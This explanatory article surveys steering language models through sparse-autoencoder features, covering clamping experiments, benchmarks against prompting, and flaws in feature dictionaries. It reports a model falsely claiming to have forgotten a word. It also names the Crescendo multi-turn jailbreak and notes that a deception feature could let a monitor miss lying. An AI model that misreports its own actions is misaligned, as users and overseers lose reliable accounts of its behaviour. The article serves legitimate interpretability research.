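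In one experiment, a user asked the model to forget a word. By default, the model falsely said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped that feature at 2×, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

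The researchers also clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation. The model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, once writing that it should be "eliminated from the internet". The researchers found this unnerving, but noted that it didn't mean the model would produce such abuse in normal use, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist.

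### Steering before sparse autoencoders

Researchers had steered models for years before this. The usual method is to record activations on prompts that express a concept and on contrasting prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector v, which they add to the activation at a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αv

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) traces this approach to work published in 2018, 2022 and 2023. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never encountered steering. He praised the model's size and how abstract some features were, but considered the advance "a difference in degree not kind".

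With an SAE, researchers can find directions that nobody has thought to look for. To build a steering vector, they have to choose the concept first and write examples of it. They found the internal-conflict feature by looking at what was active before a false answer, and might not otherwise have guessed that it was relevant.

Templeton and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven concepts, building each steering vector from only one or two examples of each kind. For gender bias and agreement, the vectors worked about as well as the features. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features worked. The comparison favoured the features, because the team had selected cases where feature steering already worked. They expected that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

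### What the experiments prove

Anthropic concluded that the features shape the model's behaviour, and so are likely to be a faithful part of how it represents the world. There is good evidence for the first claim. The researchers labelled the features by looking at text in which they were active, then clamped them in conversations where they were not, and the effects matched the labels. A direction with no connection to the bridge would be very unlikely to make the model write about it so persistently.

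The labels are less clearly right in detail. Templeton and colleagues call the feature in the last row of the table "AI Assistant" in one place and "Dialogue speakers / assistants" in another, and the text that activates it includes lines spoken by a host and a secretary. Suppressing either concept could plausibly stop the model from describing itself as an AI, so the experiment doesn't show which label is right. Similarly, features for internal conflict and for honesty both led the model to reveal the word it claimed to have forgotten. Someone who saw only the outputs could have given both features the same label.

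Nor does steering show that the model normally uses a feature in the way the label suggests. It puts a direction into activations where the model had not put it, and shows how the later layers respond. Ablation is a better test of normal use, because it takes away something that was already there. In the clamping formula, it means setting c to zero:

x′ = x − fd

Running the model again for every active feature is slow, so the researchers often estimated the effect of ablation first. They calculated how quickly the difference between the scores of two possible next words would change if the activation moved slightly along d, then multiplied this rate by f to get the feature's attribution. On two test prompts, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for the feature's activation alone.

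These methods provide separate support for some of the steering results. The addition feature was among the ten with the highest attributions when the model had to run code containing an addition function. In another test, the prompt said that John wanted to be alone and asked how he felt. The two features that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and a desire to be alone. This evidence can still mislead, because when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function.

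Successful steering also doesn't show how much of the model the dictionary covers. The formula leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so clamping the bridge feature would work just as well if the SAE had missed almost everything else. The SAE did miss a great deal. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

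Before the paper came out, Stephen Casper, a critic quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, gave a 95% probability that the researchers would choose some features that looked interpretable and test them by turning them up or down. Afterwards he complained of "cherry-picked examples". One of the paper's authors denied this, and Anthropic had published 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary. Readers can use those to judge how many features have a clear meaning, but not how often clamping a random feature has the expected effect.

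### Why extreme values weaken the evidence

Suppose a feature's activation, f, never exceeds 1 in normal use, and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(f − 3). The neuron normally outputs 0, but it outputs 7 if researchers clamp the feature at 10. If that output happens to favour words about bridges, the model will talk about bridges, and the experiment will seem to confirm the feature's label, even though the effect came through a pathway that the model never normally uses.

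Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built small examples in which an intervention activates a hidden pathway and produces exactly the behaviour the researchers expected. In other examples, the intervention causes a change that the test doesn't detect and that would appear only in a different context. They also describe harmless cases, such as a change that later layers ignore. An unnatural activation is therefore a reason for doubt, and how serious it is depends on what the researchers want to claim.

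Staying below the feature's normal maximum reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If all natural activations lay within a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both be on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle although each number is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues proved that enough swaps of this kind will produce unnatural activations for almost any shape the natural activations form. They also measured a difference between natural activations and an SAE's reconstructions, which is another reason to add the error back.

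By this standard, the 2× clamp on internal conflict is less worrying than the 10× clamp on the bridge, and ablation is less worrying than either. Researchers can also check whether an effect begins within the normal range and grows steadily, or appears only at extreme values. As a control, they can push the activation equally far in random directions. This would matter more for the forgetting experiment, where any disturbance might stop the model from giving a stock reply, than for the bridge, since a random push is unlikely to produce a consistent focus on one landmark.

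Another option is to keep the altered activations realistic. Grant and colleagues took a method that searches a model for directions matching a proposed variable and added a penalty for unnatural activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the method less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead maps the curved surface on which natural activations lie and moves along it, whereas ordinary steering cuts across in a straight line.

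### The Eiffel Tower reproduction

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the demonstration on the same model. Researchers later tried to produce a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model, with the Eiffel Tower as the subject and a publicly available SAE. They found a suitable feature in layer 15 of 32. The text that activated the feature most was clearly about the tower, and the feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

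The main difficulty was choosing the strength. Anthropic had often clamped features at 5× to 10×, which here would have meant values between about 24 and 48, but the model almost always produced gibberish above 20. Even below 20, the right value depended on the question. When the researchers added the feature's direction at a strength of 8 and asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure. At 11, the same question produced repetitive nonsense. But when they asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear reference to the tower.

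They then systematically tested a range of steering strengths, using another language model to score the answers from 0 to 2. The best strength was about twice the feature's recorded maximum, or half the length of a typical activation vector in that layer. On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Simply instructing the model to mention the tower worked better than steering it.

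Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding a fixed amount of it did, without making the answers worse. A penalty on repeated words and less random sampling made the text more fluent. The researchers also tried steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, expecting a more natural result, but this was only slightly better than using one. This is weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that single features need extreme values because the features that usually activate with them are inactive. But it isn't a direct test, because the eight features may have been near-duplicates, while the features that usually activate with a bridge feature would include ones for related subjects such as San Francisco.

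Nobody outside Anthropic knows why Claude remained fluent at 10×. Its larger size may have helped, and the bridge feature may have been an unusually good choice. The multiples may also not be comparable. In Llama, ten times the maximum would have added a vector about three times as long as the typical activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller fraction of the typical activation in Claude, 10× could have been a weaker intervention than it would have been in Llama.

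## How well feature steering controls behaviour

Golden Gate Claude showed that steering a single feature can change what a model writes. To be useful for control, steering must also change the behaviour the developer is targeting, do so without impairing the model's other abilities, and compete with simpler methods, such as adding an instruction to the prompt. Researchers have since tested feature steering against all three requirements, and it has usually fallen short.

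### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the bridge demonstration, tested 29 of Claude 3 Sonnet's features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations, with steering factors from −20 to 20, and gave the steered model multiple-choice tests. MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research, measured general ability. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias. On other questions, the model chose between positions on abortion and immigration.

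Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to accuracy. Accuracy dropped steeply outside that range, and at the extremes the model was sometimes unusable. The researchers were surprised that the safe range was the same for all 29 features.

Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideology reduced them by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not seem to be active on text about immigration. The feature specifically about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%, so choosing a feature by its label would have given less control over them.

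The effect of steering a feature for discussions of gender bias was also hard to predict. As the steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score went up by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label correctly described the text that activated the feature, but this isn't enough to predict whether amplifying the feature will make a model more or less biased.

The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, which tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut age bias by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without making the model's answers on BBQ less accurate. These effects are small, and the test was noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. In preliminary experiments, prompts had side effects comparable to those of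 steering, so such side effects may not be specific to features.

### Making a model refuse harmful requests

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They asked the model for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped features from this list, tested the model on 250 other prompts, and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

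The table gives results for two clamp values and for a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
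| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature clearly affects refusal, and steering with it worked on many kinds of harmful request besides the one that led the researchers to it. It also helped against Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Crescendo succeeded 55.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 32.6% of the time with the feature clamped at 12. The system prompt did slightly better, at 29.4%, and hardly affected the accuracy scores.

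The steered model refused too many requests, but O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its exam answers. It scored worse because it gave more wrong answers. On MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%, it chose option C far more often than any other.

Researchers also steered a feature for Western philosophy to check whether the loss of accuracy was specific to the refusal feature. Accuracy sometimes fell even further, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering also increased refusals and lowered accuracy. The losses therefore seem to come from steering itself rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. A larger dictionary might contain a feature that affects refusal more narrowly. Developers could also limit the damage by steering only when a separate classifier flags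 a prompt as suspicious.

### AxBench

Neither study compared feature steering with a wide range of alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did so for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. For each concept, another language model wrote example responses to train the methods that needed training.

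The benchmark has two tasks. In concept detection, a method scores passages by how strongly a concept is present. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage containing the concept scores higher than a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to work the concept into its answers. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

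score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Fluent text that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does incoherent text about it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

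These are averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

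LoRA trains small matrices that modify the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small modification of its activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Difference of means, the older kind of steering vector, needs only a few examples and beat SAEs at both detection and steering. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, well ahead of every form of activation steering, while SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

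Every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured SAEs. But language models had written the feature labels, and many described particular tokens when the feature may have represented something more abstract. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain some of the poor performance, but the labels can't easily explain all of it. When the researchers ignored them and chose whichever feature best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve.

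### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe is the clearest case, with nearly the best score for detection and one of the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated to it. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so it reads along the direction (1, −1). Raising s by 1 along this direction means adding (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers n by 0.5. If n has the same average with and without the concept, the difference of means is (1, 0), and adding it raises s without changing n.

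An SAE avoids part of this problem because it detects a feature with the encoder vector and steers with the decoder vector. But a decoder vector can accurately represent a concept and still be a poor way to make the model write about it, depending on what the later layers do with the vector.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish between input features, which mainly track the text the model is reading, and output features, which mainly affect what it writes next. One input feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". One would expect this if later layers use the feature to predict the next word. An output feature in layer 22 most strongly promoted forms of the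 word "hair", though none of these were among the tokens that activated it most. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues multiply a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives the tokens the direction favours most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely one of those tokens becomes. This output score needs only one run of the model and no examples of the concept. High scores were rare in the first half of the network and much more common in the last third. Few features scored highly as both input and output features.

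The team then repeated the AxBench steering task on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Layer | SAE score in AxBench | Repeat, all features | Repeat, output features only | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but in layer 31 most of it appeared before they removed any features. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain this. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the steering average, whereas the scores for prompting cover all 500 concepts. Selecting features seems to help, particularly in layer 20, but this comparison overstates how much it narrows the gap with prompting.

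Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, concentrated on the labels. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag by subject, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On subjects from several of the site's forums, SAEs then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and stayed ahead. Their procedure included Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference, which suggests that inaccurate labels were a large part of the original problem.

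Even an accurate feature label may hold only at certain steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose most activating text contained statements such as a chatbot's reminder that it is an AI. Steering these features switched one model's output to a contemplative voice and another's to a collective "we". They recommend testing a feature at several strengths, together with related features and against random directions, before labelling it.

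### Why strong steering degrades text

Steering can take a model from mentioning a concept occasionally to repeating it constantly within a narrow range of strengths, partly because of the softmax function at the end of the model. Adding a fixed amount to a token's score before the softmax multiplies its odds by the exponential of that amount. If "hair" has a probability of 0.1% and steering adds 5 to its score while the other scores stay the same, the probability rises to about 13%. Doubling the strength, so that steering adds 10, raises it to about 96%. Repetition can also reinforce itself, because each new "hair" becomes part of the text that the model continues.

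Strong steering also weakens the other information in the residual stream. Transformers typically rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. If researchers add a vector at right angles to the activation and r times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + r²) of the size it would have had without steering. At r = 0.5, about the best strength in the Eiffel Tower reproduction, the original content keeps 89% of its size. At r = 3, equivalent to ten times the feature's maximum in that model, it keeps only 32%, so later layers receive a much weaker signal about what the user asked.

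Wu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in AxBench. For every method with an adjustable strength, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers they tested, the steered concept also began to disappear from the answers past a certain strength.

A fixed push is also unlike what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard on every token, including those where the concept has no place. They therefore trained a method that sets the strength separately for each token:

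x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · v

Here v is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how much of v to add for a given activation x. When the ReLU outputs zero, the method leaves the activation unchanged.

### The best results from 2026

The most successful version of this method, called A-PSR, steers every layer and learns to reproduce the activations that a prompt would have caused. On AxBench, it scored 1.120 on a layer 20 set of concepts for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting. The gain came from answers that included the concept more strongly, though on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. These results show that activation steering can compete with prompting on this benchmark, but they don't show that dictionaries are a good source of directions, because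 A-PSR doesn't use SAE features. A-PSR also needs a working prompt to learn from.

Steering may be more useful alongside a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them with prompting alone and 93.1% when the researchers added a single-layer version of their steering method, with almost no loss of coherence. In some other models, the combination made the text less coherent.

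Work on SAEs has moved from single features to combinations. When a large dictionary splits one concept across several features, the usual statistics may rank only some of them highly. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, combined the 50 top-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. They then added features that pointed in similar directions to the top-ranked ones. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. The same change made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B.

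In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026), steering with SAE features beat prompting on a narrow task. The model had to write a question about a given topic, and steering was used to control which of seven kinds of question it asked, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise measured how often each feature was active in examples of each kind, then combined 100 features to bring the model's pattern of activity closer to that of the target kind. On Gemma 2 9B, steering worked better than prompting for five of the seven kinds, counting only settings that kept the questions fluent and well formed. The result deserves some caution because the language model that judged the questions had also filtered the examples used to build the steering vectors.

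A steering method that scores well on one task can still cause damage elsewhere, as the refusal experiment showed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on both Gemma 2 models using 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attacks. No form of activation steering, not even A-PSR, expressed the concept more strongly than the paper's main prompting method without causing more side effects. SAEs and difference of means generally had worse trade-offs than methods trained specifically to steer.

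The side effects also tended to be worse when prompts were not in English. Yang and colleagues built the interventions from English examples, then gave the smaller model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as it did with English prompts, but for 11 of 13 methods, including prompting, the responses lost more relevance to the instruction than they did in English.

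Their overall ranking gives equal weight to eleven kinds of side effect, so a developer who cared about only one or two might prefer a different method. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, which they can't do with prompting. But these comparisons all used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and in AxBench prompting improved greatly from the smaller model to the larger one, so the results give little reason to expect SAE steering to overtake prompting in a frontier model.

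Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it better suited to research than to products. A researcher checking a feature's label can accept some loss of fluency if the effect on the text is clear.

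## What feature dictionaries miss and distort

To explain a model with features, researchers need a dictionary that covers what the model represents and whose features are active whenever their labels apply. Tests since 2024 have found that dictionaries do not fully meet either requirement. Some results also cast doubt on whether a model has one correct list of features.

### Rare concepts

Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many things the model had learned about, such as some London boroughs. To check whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. The model generated a description of each feature from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, so a feature for mid-20th-century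 physicists in general did not count.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in text. The team looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working features, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features for an even chance.

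This is to be expected from how SAEs learn. A feature that is almost never active hardly changes the average loss, so describing common concepts in finer detail lowers the loss more. However, the SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training text, so the experiment can't show which of the two a concept has to be common in.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with a feature for places in New York state. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would have to know which combination to look for.

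Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested coverage in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. Some directions were thousands of times more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Yet the reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance, similar to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

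When the researchers made every direction equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still accounted for about 67% of the variance, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. With 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, the test was more crowded than reality, and so harder. In the team's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, 80 to 320 features were active in 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial directions also occurred independently, unlike real concepts, which made the test easier.

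### What the reconstruction leaves out

The share of variance doesn't show how much the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. Researchers measure this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running the later layers on it, and checking how much worse the model predicts text.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 and scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the whole activation with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has avoided 9.82 of the 10 points of damage, so it scores 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

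Gao and colleagues therefore proposed comparing GPT-4 with models trained using less computation instead. With the reconstruction in place at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so this doesn't mean that the dictionary captured a tenth of GPT-4.

If the error consisted only of rare features that the SAE had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would gradually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

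error ≈ Bx

An SAE that made every activation x 10% too small would have an error of 0.1x, which a matrix applied to x could predict perfectly. For real SAEs, the best matrix accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and Engels and colleagues showed that it was not mainly correcting for this kind of shrinkage. They could predict the size of the error even better than its direction. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

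The predictable part of the error probably includes missing features, since a feature the SAE missed is still a direction in x. This part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes with the same number of active features. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will not eliminate the unpredictable part.

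The unpredictable part of the SAE's error also made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size, just as the predictable part did. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstruction and features that were harder to interpret. A slower, more careful search for the best combination of features barely reduced the unpredictable part. Using the output of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more, which suggests that some of what one layer's dictionary can't explain comes from computation elsewhere.

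### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide one feature into several, as when Sonnet's San Francisco feature became eleven. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Such splitting does little harm, because a researcher who wants all tokens starting with L can use both features.

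Absorption is more serious. It occurs when a general feature goes silent in specific cases where it should be active, because a narrower feature has taken over its role. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and t its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is s + t, and an SAE can describe it in two ways:

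| Features in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | Both | s + t | 2 |
| s and the combination s + t | Only the combination | s + t | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower training loss, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce this result. If the general feature's encoder vector is s − t, its reading is 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short".

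Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four features. The SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE merged the general feature's direction into the specific feature's and stopped activating the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

They then found the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Its feature 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of the feature's activations that fall on S words with the share of S words that activate it, and 1 is perfect.) On "short", feature 6510 was inactive, but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active. When the model had to name the word's first letter, switching off feature 1085 had a far larger effect than switching off any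 other feature. The effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction. The model therefore still represented the first letter of "short", but through feature 1085 instead of feature 6510.

Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is weakly active.

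Researchers usually label a feature by reading text that activates it, so they won't notice text that should have activated it but did not. If a deception feature failed to activate on some deceptive text, a monitor that relied on it could miss some forms of lying, even though the feature looked reliable in every example the researchers had read.

### Different runs, different features

Training an SAE begins with random numbers. If a model has one true set of features, SAEs that start from different numbers should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7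 with its counterpart's. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

In Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features had 42% of them in common. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features had only 30% in common. Even when the researchers compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

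Features without a counterpart were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the text that activated it. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, although TopK SAEs are usually better at reconstruction.

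A larger study suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than these figures imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted how often each feature from one SAE reappeared in the others, this time comparing only decoder vectors. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

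The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to detect superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

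Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a flat surface with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises this way, so that the region is a real property of the model while the particular features depend on chance.

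Dictionaries also differ when only their size changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature duplicated it. Both happened, so a larger dictionary partly extends a smaller one and partly describes the same things differently.

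Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the decoder vectors of other SAEs to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other parts. These parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries.

Larger dictionaries would form such combinations because, like absorption, they reduce the number of features active at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it hides the fact that colour and shape are separate variables.

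### Plausible features from random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by having a language model describe its features and then test the descriptions on new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAEs trained on the activations of Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

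Descriptions of features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a random one-layer transformer had done worse than the trained one. Random networks also did relatively badly in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

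The features suggest an explanation. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A random network contains no learned information about these names, but it turns the same token into similar activations each time. An SAE can detect that pattern, and a language model can easily describe it.

Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of distinct tokens, while features from random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes this kind of test easily, since it responds to Greek text and photographs. But the experiment undermines the use of a high average score as evidence that a whole dictionary reflects what a model has learned.

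In a related test of the SAE rather than the model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but restricted the directions their features could learn. In one version, every decoder vector had to stay within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing specific facts, such as which country Paris is in, they scored up to 0.78, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. They explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%.

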